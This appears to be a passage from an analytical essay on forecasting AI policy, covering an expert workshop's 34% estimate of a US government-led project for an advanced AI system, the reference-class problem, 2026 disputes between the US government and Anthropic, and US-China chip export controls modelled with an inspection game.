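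A project counts as government-led only if the government both decides when to start and stop developing the model and acquires a copy of the finished model to use as it sees fit. Anderson-Samways and Delaney give two examples that don't qualify. In one, the White House gets daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but the company keeps the model. In the other, a law makes companies hand over a copy of any militarily important model, but the government has no say in the training. Ordinary regulation, such as state or federal AI law, doesn't count either.

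Participants had to assume that AIR-10 is first developed in the United States by the end of 2035. The 34% forecast is conditional on this, so it can't be scored if AIR-10 arrives later or is first developed in another country.

### How the participants reached 34%

Anderson-Samways and Delaney listed 82 possible participants and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. The policy experts had worked at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA, IARPA and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies. The group met online for three hours and followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method that doesn't require participants to agree on a number.

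After training in how to express uncertainty, each participant privately entered a probability and the reasons for it. Participants then saw each other's numbers and reasons, under pseudonyms, and could revise their own. Next, they received the data on past innovations, with a tool for weighting them, and could revise again. Finally, a facilitator from RAND led a discussion and participants entered their last forecasts, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney averaged with equal weights.

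The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. The groups are so small that one person changing their estimate by 30 points would shift the group's average by five or six, so the gap may not mean much. If it is real, it resembles the result of the 2022 tournament, where people with good general forecasting records tended to predict little change.

Participants also gave 90% intervals, which ran on average from 11% to 61%. Anderson-Samways and Delaney told them to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all available information, and to give the range that person's answer would probably fall in. The interval therefore measures how far participants thought better information and reasoning might move them. It does not affect the Brier score. Even a forecaster who was right to say 34% could expect a score of about 0.22, little better than the 0.25 for saying 50%.

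Participants also split the 34% among five forms that a government-led project could take.

| Form | What it means | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories, public or private, in one project | 14% |
| Private contractor | One company volunteers for a government contract and does all the work | 9% |
| Government laboratory | One government laboratory does all the work | 4% |
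| Nationalisation | One company starts the work, and a government laboratory takes it over and finishes | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to do the work | 3% |

Four participants favoured a consortium because they thought the government wouldn't want to pick a winner among the companies. Two pointed out that it was also the broadest category, since any two laboratories would qualify. Government laboratories scored low because they are far behind the companies in computing power and especially in talent. Participants thought there were political obstacles to nationalisation and compulsion, and one noted that none of the past innovations had involved nationalisation. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if the chance were 4% each time, there would be no nationalisation in 35 cases about 24% of the time.

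Faster AI progress could make a government project either more or less likely. Four participants thought AIR-10 might arrive too soon for a slow-moving government to set up a project. But three thought a close race with China would make a government project more likely, and fast progress could cause such a race. So a forecaster who knew exactly how fast AI would improve might still not know whether to raise or lower the 34% estimate.

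### Why discussion changed so little

Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that the workshop changed few minds. They cite an R² of 0.9 between first and final forecasts, which means that a straight-line fit to the first forecasts accounts for 90% of the variation in the final ones. But R² measures whether people kept their positions relative to one another, so a high value doesn't by itself show that few people changed their minds. If everyone had raised their forecast by 20 points, R² would have been 1.

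Eight of the 11 participants wrote that the data on past innovations had led them to raise their forecasts, but the changes were fairly small on average. The correlation between first and final forecasts was about 0.95, while the correlation between the forecasts made after seeing the data and the final ones was only 0.86. Some participants therefore probably changed their forecasts when they saw the data and moved back toward their first ones during the discussion. The participants as a group didn't become more certain, as the average width of their intervals went from 48.9 points to 50.1.

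The data may have had little influence on participants' forecasts, even where they pointed clearly in one direction. The workshop's tool gave a 59% chance of a government-led project when all the groups of past innovations were weighted equally, and participants' final estimate was 25 points lower. They also estimated a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control such a project if there was one. A simple average of the past cases gives 77%, but Anderson-Samways and Delaney calculated this only afterwards, so participants hadn't seen it. Their estimate was 31 points below that figure, not much more than the 25-point gap from the figure they had seen.

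The experts may have already considered the main arguments, or three hours may have been too short to change their minds. Anderson-Samways and Delaney think the lack of agreement shows that the question is very hard, and they warn readers against relying on their own intuitions instead. Nobody in the room had the answer to share, because the question was what Nye calls a mystery.

### The reference-class problem

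Anderson-Samways and Delaney sorted the 35 innovations into five reference classes, using lists that other people had compiled for other purposes.

| Reference class | What qualifies | Share government-led |
|---|---|---|
| Past AI systems | US models with over 1,000 citations that Epoch AI considers historically significant | 23% |
| General-purpose technologies | Technologies that spread across the economy and have many uses | 40% |
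| Dual-use technologies | Technologies with both beneficial and harmful applications | 57% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | Feasible but difficult technologies that a serious field was trying to build | 63% |
| Megaprojects | Projects costing more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |

Each class has a plausible argument for it. Companies have built most of the important AI systems so far, and they might continue to do so. Private firms also have good reason to develop a technology with many commercial uses, because it is profitable. But governments often pay for work that is too risky or expensive for firms, and they care about anything with military uses. AIR-10 will probably have all five features and so belong to all five classes, which makes its base rate 23% or 78% depending on the feature used.

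Even whether a project belongs to a class can be arguable. Whether AIR-10 is a megaproject, for example, depends on when it arrives and which costs are included. The threshold of 0.1% of US GDP is roughly $30 billion today, and GPT-4.5 cost perhaps $400 million to train. If the cost of the largest training runs keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, a single run will pass $30 billion around 2028. The data centres that a company builds for its training runs may pass it much sooner.

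The lists are also short. The smallest samples that could produce the five percentages are 3 of 13, 2 of 5, 4 of 7, 5 of 8 and 7 of 9. These add up to 42 cases, but there are only 35 innovations, so some must appear in more than one class. If the samples are that small, the 95% confidence intervals are about 5% to 54% for past AI and 40% to 97% for megaprojects, which overlap. Including or excluding one project can also change a rate noticeably. Anderson-Samways and Delaney left the Human Genome Project off the dual-use list because it wasn't purely American. Adding it to a class of seven as a government-led project would raise the rate from 57% to 63%.

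The obvious next step is to combine the classes, but the answer then depends on how one does it.

| Method | Chance of a government-led project |
|---|---|
| Simple average of the five rates | 52% |
| Average without megaprojects | 46% |
| Half the weight on past AI, the rest shared equally | 41% |
| Half the weight on megaprojects, the rest shared equally | 62% |
| The workshop's tool, all classes weighted equally | 59% |

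The tool's 59% differs from the simple average because it comes from a regression. The tool estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of a government-led project, then predicts that chance for a technology with all five features. Its 90% interval runs from 21% to 88%.

Ideally, a forecaster would use past projects that resemble AIR-10 in every important respect. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised choosing the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But each added requirement removes cases, and very few projects, if any, have been major AI systems, megaprojects and dual-use technologies at once. The narrowest possible class contains only AIR-10 itself, so it has no past outcomes to base a forecast on.

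The rates for the wide classes don't determine the rate for the narrow one either. Write *G* for "the project is government-led", *A* for "it is an AI system" and *M* for "it is a megaproject". The data give *P*(*G* | *A*) = 0.23 and *P*(*G* | *M*) = 0.78, while the forecaster wants *P*(*G* | *A*, *M*), which could be anything from 0 to 1. An extra assumption can fill the gap. If being an AI system and being a megaproject are independent of each other, both among government-led projects and among private ones, the odds combine like this:

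$$O(G \mid A, M) = \frac{O(G \mid A) \times O(G \mid M)}{O(G)}$$

Here *O* stands for odds, the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. The top of the fraction is 0.30 × 3.55, or about 1.06. If half of all major technologies were government-led, *O*(*G*) is 1 and the answer is 51%. If only a fifth were, the answer is 81%, and if 70% were, it is 31%. But the share of "all major technologies" that were government-led is also a base rate, and it depends on which technologies count as major, so the calculation still requires choosing a class, only at a different step.

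The outcome won't settle the choice of class either. A government-led project to build AIR-10 is about 3.4 times as likely under the 78% rate as under the 23% rate, and a private company building it is about 3.5 times as likely under the 23% rate as under the 78% rate. Either result should shift opinions a little, but people who strongly favoured different classes could reasonably go on disagreeing. It would take many cases like AIR-10 to pick a class with confidence.

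### Does the problem affect every kind of probability?

The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that all the main accounts of probability have versions of this problem, including those that don't treat probabilities as frequencies. If a probability is how often something happens within a class of cases, somebody has to choose the class. The workshop's participants were stating how strongly they believed something, which doesn't obviously require a class, but if Hájek is right, their estimates face a version of the problem too.

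The classical account, for instance, counts equally possible cases, so someone has to decide what the cases are. If the builder of AIR-10 could be a company, a government laboratory or a government-led consortium, the probability that the government runs the project is two in three. If the cases are just a private builder and a public one, it is one in two. On the logical account, probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and the result changes with how one describes the evidence. The propensity account treats probability as the tendency of a certain kind of situation to produce a result, so someone has to decide what kind of situation this is.

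Someone who treats probability purely as personal belief can avoid the problem by accepting any consistent set of beliefs. Estimates of 5% and 95% are then equally acceptable, and Hájek objects that this view doesn't explain why anyone should use probabilities to guide decisions. If forecasters add the sensible rule that beliefs should follow known frequencies, they must again decide which frequencies to follow.

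Hájek offers a partial solution, which is to treat conditional probability as the basic notion. There is then no single probability of a government project, only a probability given that AIR-10 is a megaproject, another given that it is an AI system, and so on. The 23% and the 78% no longer contradict each other, because they are conditional on different descriptions of AIR-10. He concedes that people still wouldn't know which probability to act on, and planners need to know that.

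*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. A car insurer, for example, can group its customers in several ways and keep the grouping that best predicts next year's accidents. Only one system will be the first AIR-10, so nobody can choose a reference class for it this way.

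Forecasters in that position usually look at several classes, weight them by similarity and widen their intervals, and the workshop did all three. Using several classes shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of class, but selecting the classes is also a hidden weighting. Megaprojects and ambitious science projects both favour difficult, expensive work, so counting them separately raises the average. Explicit weights at least let other people see and dispute the judgement. Wider intervals reflect the uncertainty, but a range of 21% to 88% excludes very little. Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that policymakers should prefer measures that help regardless of who builds AIR-10, such as protecting models from theft.

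### Two other forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the bolder prediction in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that there would be "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 13% chance that a government project would develop transformative AI. These two forecasts and the workshop's 34% are about different events, so the 34% is not a compromise between the other two.

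| Forecast | What has to happen | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | The government has some form of AGI project | 2027 or 2028 |
| Workshop, 34% | A government-led project builds and acquires the first AIR-10 | 2035, assuming someone in the US develops it by then |
| Metaculus, 13% | A government project develops the first transformative AI | When transformative AI arrives |

Aschenbrenner's AGI is about as capable as AIR-10, since both would fit roughly a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. But he predicted only that a government project would exist, and one could start in 2028 and still lose to a company. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the government starts a project in time and a 40% chance that this project then reaches that level first. The chance of both is 32%, close to the workshop's figure, so someone could agree with Aschenbrenner and the workshop. His prediction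 is also easy to meet because he predicted only "some form of" project. A consortium would count, and so might a loose partnership that failed both of the workshop's tests.

The Metaculus question also uses a different threshold, transformative AI rather than AIR-10. Some workshop participants expected the government to pay more attention to systems that are later and more dramatic than AIR-10, which would make a government project more likely for transformative AI. The lower Metaculus figure therefore probably reflects some real disagreement, though the wording of the questions makes it hard to say how much. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also worry that confident claims about a coming US project could be self-fulfilling, by prompting other countries to start their own, so Aschenbrenner's prediction may be a reflexive forecast.

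### What Washington did in 2026

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

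In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one.

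ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department "reasonably feared" the company might change the model to stop it doing national-security work. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California decision, because a bad motive on Anthropic's part didn't matter under the law before them. Anthropic says it is considering further review. A forecaster who had foreseen the whole dispute could still have been marked right or wrong on "Will the courts uphold the designation?" depending on which designation the question meant.

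The other episode lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received an export-control order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The order required Anthropic to block access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

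The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government had heard about the jailbreak from Amazon.

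On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Gold reports that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

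Neither episode matches any of the workshop's five forms, which are all ways for the government to get a model built for its own use. In the Pentagon dispute, the government was a customer that disliked a supplier's terms and then tried to keep that supplier out of its work. In June it decided who could use two finished models, but it had not directed their training or acquired them. Anderson-Samways and Delaney had explicitly excluded this kind of control in a note saying that the government must be able to deploy its own copy "rather than just regulating the corporate partner's deployment". The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 doesn't meet the definition either.

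The list of options covered every way of answering yes, but the other 66% includes both a government that leaves AI companies alone and one that shuts off their best models overnight. Anyone who read that 66% as the chance that the government would not interfere would have been badly misled. Four participants expected the government to support the private sector and let it lead, partly because of pro-market principles. They may still be right about who builds AIR-10, but their view was a poor guide to how the government would treat Anthropic in 2026. Anderson-Samways and Delaney do not mention an export order or a ban on a supplier in any of the reasons they list.

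This also weakens the Popperian argument that political forecasters have the easier job. Export controls and supply-chain rules were known options in 2025, but a government has hundreds of such powers, and it could use most of them against an AI company in several ways. The June order also depended on another company's report about one jailbreak, which forecasters could not have predicted from base rates.

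The two episodes give little reason to raise or lower the 34%. They show that the government is willing to use coercive legal powers against a leading AI company, which makes the 3% for compulsion look a little low. The Pentagon has also driven away a company that could have become its contractor or joined a consortium, and contracting and consortia made up 23 of the 34 points. But if the pressure had worked and Anthropic had signed a new contract on the Pentagon's terms, Anderson-Samways and Delaney would have classed the arrangement as voluntary, because their definition of compulsion requires a legal instrument.

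The workshop's question is unresolved, because nobody has built AIR-10. Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up, well short of tenfold, although they were measuring something slightly different. Aschenbrenner's prediction can't be marked wrong until the end of 2028.

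## US chip export controls and China's replies

In both of its 2026 disputes with Anthropic, the US government faced a company that had to obey American law. US export controls on AI chips target China, a rival state that can respond with its own rules. Since October 2022, each government has changed its policy several times, and people published forecasts of many of those changes.

### From the first controls to DeepSeek

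In October 2022, two years sooner than Kokotajlo had predicted, the United States began requiring a licence to sell AI chips above a set performance level to China. Officials normally refused to grant one. Nvidia soon designed the A800 and the H800, two chips for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits.

Forecasters then had to judge whether the United States would restrict those as well. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, 51 people gave a final probability of 10% that it would restrict the A800 before 10 November 2023. The question closed as "No", for a Brier score of 0.01. That score makes the forecast look better than it was, because the Commerce Department published tighter rules covering the A800 in October 2023. The rules generally took effect in mid-November, days after the question's deadline. A Chinese company that had taken the 10% to mean its supply was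 safe would have been badly misled.

In March 2024 the department revised the rules again in a 166-page document. Money.ro's *Washingtonul a revizuit regulile menite să îngreuneze accesul Chinei la cipuri* reports that the department planned to keep updating the restrictions, in effect an official forecast of more tightening.

The controls were supposed to slow Chinese AI companies. In January 2025 one of them, DeepSeek, released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek said that training R1's base model had taken 2,048 H800s and about $5.6 million of chip time. That figure excluded staff, research and earlier experiments, but Nvidia still lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day.

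Forecasters had less reason to be surprised than investors did. In October 2024, Metaculus users gave an 83% chance that China would have a frontier AI lab before 2026. But the question didn't cover cost, and DeepSeek's low cost alarmed the market. With algorithmic efficiency rising at least threefold a year, somebody was likely to match a leading model at low cost before long. DeepSeek may also have obtained its chips legally, since Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until the October 2023 rules. So the surprise mostly reflects a failure to forecast the technology, even though it changed the policy debate.

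### The reversals of 2025

In the same month, the outgoing Biden administration announced a much wider set of controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions for certain allies and for small orders. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's prediction that the policy would help build "a trusted technological ecosystem" and Nvidia's prediction that it would do nothing for American security. Both predictions assumed the rule would be enforced, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce it and formally withdrew it in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

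US policy on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China after the 2023 rules, changed twice in four months. The administration restricted the chip in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge for unsold stock. In July, the administration agreed to let sales resume. Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025) discuss the unusual 15% fee for that permission in *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim*.

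In early August a small play-money market, *NVIDIA blocked from selling H20 chips to China at August end?*, gave a 20% chance that the United States would be prohibiting sales at the end of the month. It wasn't, so the forecast's squared error was 0.04. But the question covered only US policy, and Nvidia's sales also depended on China, which was by then playing down its interest in the chip. In late August Nvidia dropped China from its sales forecast, and Fortune (2025) reports that it also warned investors about scrutiny from both governments. By December Nvidia had lost its entire share of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

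China could also withhold its own exports. In December 2024 it replied to wider US chip controls by banning sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and that its export controls helped make the United States back down in the 2025 trade war. Those controls also covered rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. After Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea, China suspended the mineral ban for a year from November 2025 and paused additional controls on rare earths.

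BISI, a London think tank, judged in *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* that China would probably keep its mineral restrictions as leverage even after chip sales resumed. That was about half right, because China kept the power to enforce the mineral ban but continued to suspend it.

### American permission and Chinese refusal

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, the best chip of its previous generation, Hopper, to approved Chinese customers. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put the chip's computing performance at 13 times that of the H20. The formal rule followed in January. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that officials would now review each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The chips had to pass through the United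 States for testing, and the government would collect a 25% tariff on them there. Shipments to China also couldn't exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

Several analysts expected large consequences. Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, warned that exporting such hardware was "possibly decisive in the AI race", and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the decision transformational (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). TechInsights estimated that Chinese demand would be $40–50 billion without constraints. In March 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips (*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer*, 2026).

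Far fewer chips reached China than the US approved. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Buyers had pulled back after guidance from their own government (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

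By November, several large Chinese companies each had about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because China had not approved their import (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, about 2% of its revenue, and said it had stopped shipping them (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*).

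These figures are hard to reconcile. Even at $20,000 a chip, the 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong would be worth $12 billion, five times what Nvidia says it sold in the quarter. Intermediaries may be holding chips that Nvidia hasn't yet counted as sold, or the two anonymous sources for the 600,000 figure may be wrong. The number of chips in a warehouse is a secret in Nye's sense, so outsiders scoring a forecast would have to estimate the outcome as well.

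Chinese companies were keener to buy the chips than their government was to let them. CNA reports that the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the export rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list prices. Beijing wanted to protect its own chipmakers and, according to Engadget, worried that chips that had passed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities. If that report is right, the American condition for allowing the sales, that the chips pass through the United States, gave China a reason to refuse them.

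### The rule on rented computing power

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in other countries. Overseas data centres came to supply about 30% of their AI computing power, according to one analyst's estimate in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. In January 2024, will_aldred asked Metaculus forecasters, in *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (2024), whether the US would limit a similar kind of access before 2025. They gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen.

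On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, roughly 760 H200s. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also generally need one, because of suspected smuggling.

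The rule came out during a scandal that nobody could have predicted from either government's interests. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a former executive of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. They write that Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied the board. But the department had already planned to replace the diffusion rule by the end of September, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). The scandal, an accident like Napoleon's cold in MacIntyre's account, may have affected the new rule's content or timing, but a forecaster unaware of it could still have expected a new rule.

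The next day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* suggested that rare-earth restrictions might return. A week later, China instead extended its suspension of the mineral ban to 27 January 2027 (Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026)). The extension is short, and a Chinese scholar quoted by Hindustan Times said Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch".

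In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill. One would block sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after Hopper, for at least 18 months (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The package had not yet passed. Only weeks earlier Trump had suggested the United States might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

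### Errors of size, date and direction

| Forecast | Outcome | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021: US chip controls in 2024 | October 2022 | Date |
| Commerce Department, March 2024: more updates to tighten the rules | Tightened in January 2025, loosened from May to December 2025, tightened in November 2026 | Direction, for over a year |
| TechInsights, December 2025: $40–50 billion of H200 demand | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in a quarter, then none | Size |
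| Doshi, December 2025: exports possibly decisive | Few chips arrived | Size, so far |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026: China may revive mineral or rare-earth curbs | China extended its suspension | Direction, so far |

TechInsights estimated what Chinese buyers would want if nothing stopped them, so it would be unfair to grade its figure as a sales forecast. If the figure was for a year, four quarters like the one that ended in October would have come to about a fifth of it. But TechInsights, like IFP in its calculation the following March, examined limits on supply, and the main obstacle turned out to be the Chinese government. The large orders for weaker graphics cards suggest that TechInsights was roughly right about how much Chinese companies wanted to spend. Just before the H200 decision, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) took the safer approach of working out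 the consequences of several export quantities instead of predicting one.

A forecast can score well even if the event happens soon after the deadline. The forecasters who gave a 1% chance to limits on cloud computing before 2025 earned a nearly perfect score, but the United States imposed much the same restrictions less than two years after their deadline.

Forecasts do the most damage to a plan when they get the direction of policy wrong. A company that builds its supply chain around tighter export controls has prepared for the right problem if they tighten slightly, but if they loosen, its competitors may buy chips it had given up on. None of the forecasters named here put a probability on the American loosening before it began. The United States had tightened its rules in 2022, 2023 and January 2025, so the trend was toward tighter controls. Extending that trend would have failed because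 a few people were able to reverse it, which is also why Kokotajlo's forecast about technology companies' politics failed. *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports* (Miller, 2025) describes a year of presidential tweets, dinners with chief executives, and senior officials hired and fired. Huang had lobbied for the H200 decision for months.

Several people saw that China might refuse to buy the H200. Shortly before the H200 decision, reporters asked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang whether Beijing would let companies buy the chip, and he answered, "We have no clue" (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unsure if China would buy its H200 chips*). Soon after the decision, an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations noted early reports that China might reject the chips as it had rejected the H20. By mid-January newspapers were reporting that China was blocking the chips,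 and Metaculus' *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed* listed this among the reasons to doubt that better chips would be allowed. The direction of China's response was therefore foreseeable, though nobody quoted here estimated its probability, and the H20 was the only close precedent.

According to Octagon AI's *Nvidia H200 chips delivered to China before 2027?* (2026), a machine-written summary from May, prediction-market traders expected some H200s to reach China by the end of the year. They were right, but the question didn't cover how many chips would arrive.

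### An inspection game

Even a forecaster who knows exactly what each side wants may be unable to predict what either will do. Game theorists show this with an inspection game. A smuggler decides whether to send a banned shipment of chips, and an agency decides whether to inspect, without either seeing the other's choice. The smuggler gains 2 if the shipment isn't inspected, loses 6 if caught, and gets 0 by not sending it. The agency loses 1 by inspecting and 4 if smuggling goes undetected. An inspection always finds the chips.

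| | Agency inspects | Agency doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Smuggler ships** | Smuggler −6, agency −1 | Smuggler 2, agency −4 |
| **Smuggler abstains** | Smuggler 0, agency −1 | Smuggler 0, agency 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the agency always inspected, the smuggler would not ship, and the agency would spend money on inspections that found nothing. If it stopped inspecting, the smuggler would start shipping, and inspections would be worth the money again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, both act unpredictably.

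Let *q* be the probability of an inspection and *p* the probability of smuggling. The smuggler is willing to go either way only if shipping is worth the same as abstaining:

$$2(1-q) - 6q = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{2}{8} = 0.25$$

The agency is willing to go either way only if an inspection costs as much as the smuggling it expects to miss:

$$-1 = -4p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.25$$

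So the smuggler ships a quarter of the time, and the government inspects a quarter of the time. Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. Suppose the government raises a caught smuggler's loss from 6 to 14. The first equation becomes 2(1 − *q*) − 14*q* = 0, and *q* falls to 2/16, or 0.125. The second equation doesn't contain the penalty, so *p* stays at 0.25. The heavier penalty therefore halves the rate of inspections and leaves the rate of smuggling unchanged. The chance that a smuggled shipment goes unchecked, *p*(1 − *q*), rises from about 0.19 to 0.22.

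Cheaper inspections would reduce smuggling. If an inspection cost 0.5 instead of 1, *p* would fall to 0.125. This is a reason to support measures such as the Chip Security Act, one of the three bills before Congress. The Act would require exported chips to carry a way of tracking their location or monitoring stock.

A forecaster who knows every number in the game can still only give a probability of 0.25, with an expected Brier score of about 0.19. That is not much better than the score of 0.25 from a forecast of 0.5. Better intelligence about motives wouldn't help, because the forecaster already knows them perfectly. Knowing the smuggler's choice in advance would help, but if the agency could also learn it, it would inspect exactly the right shipments and the smuggler would change plans.

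The model is heavily simplified, with one smuggler, one shipment and no later rounds in which either side learns. It assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs and calculate carefully, which real smugglers and agencies may not do. It also gives the smuggler no other route. Hindustan Times reports that IFP had forecast that, by the end of 2027, smuggling would supply about 7% of China's advanced computing power and rented overseas data centres nearly a third, so the game describes the workaround that IFP expected to be the smaller of the two.

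The agency in the model also cares only about smuggling, while real officials answer to people with other aims. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. The model leaves out China's government, which can refuse chips that the United States has approved.

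### What forecasters could predict

The same game gives some support to the view that the contest was partly predictable. If 1,000 smugglers each face a separate game and choose independently, the share who ship will almost always be between about 22% and 28%. So a forecast that smuggling will continue at about the same rate is very safe, unless a new rule or a large arrest affects all the smugglers at once.

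Smuggling has continued, though outsiders struggle to measure it. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. That doesn't prove smuggling, because Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese companies mostly train their best models on chips of that class through partners abroad, which would presumably leave the same patterns. Lawrence (2023) asked Metaculus users to forecast exports of controlled chips to China, but the site annulled all three parts of the question in March 2025.

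China's drive to make its own chips was even easier to foresee. In October 2024, the Metaculus forecast was 95% that a single Chinese company would order more than 20,000 AI chips designed and made in China before 2027 (*Will a Chinese firm make a large order of domestic AI chips*). James reported in August 2026 that domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market, which makes that outcome look very likely. China's incentive was strong and visible, like that of the oil producers Pierre Wack studied at Shell. Each American restriction gave China another reason to reduce its dependence, and so did each reversal, because it showed that permission could be withdrawn.

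The same forecasters did less well on a related question, giving a 31% chance that a Chinese company would place a large order for chips from the United States or its allies before 2027. If graphics cards count as AI chips, the orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent probably mean the answer is "Yes" here too.

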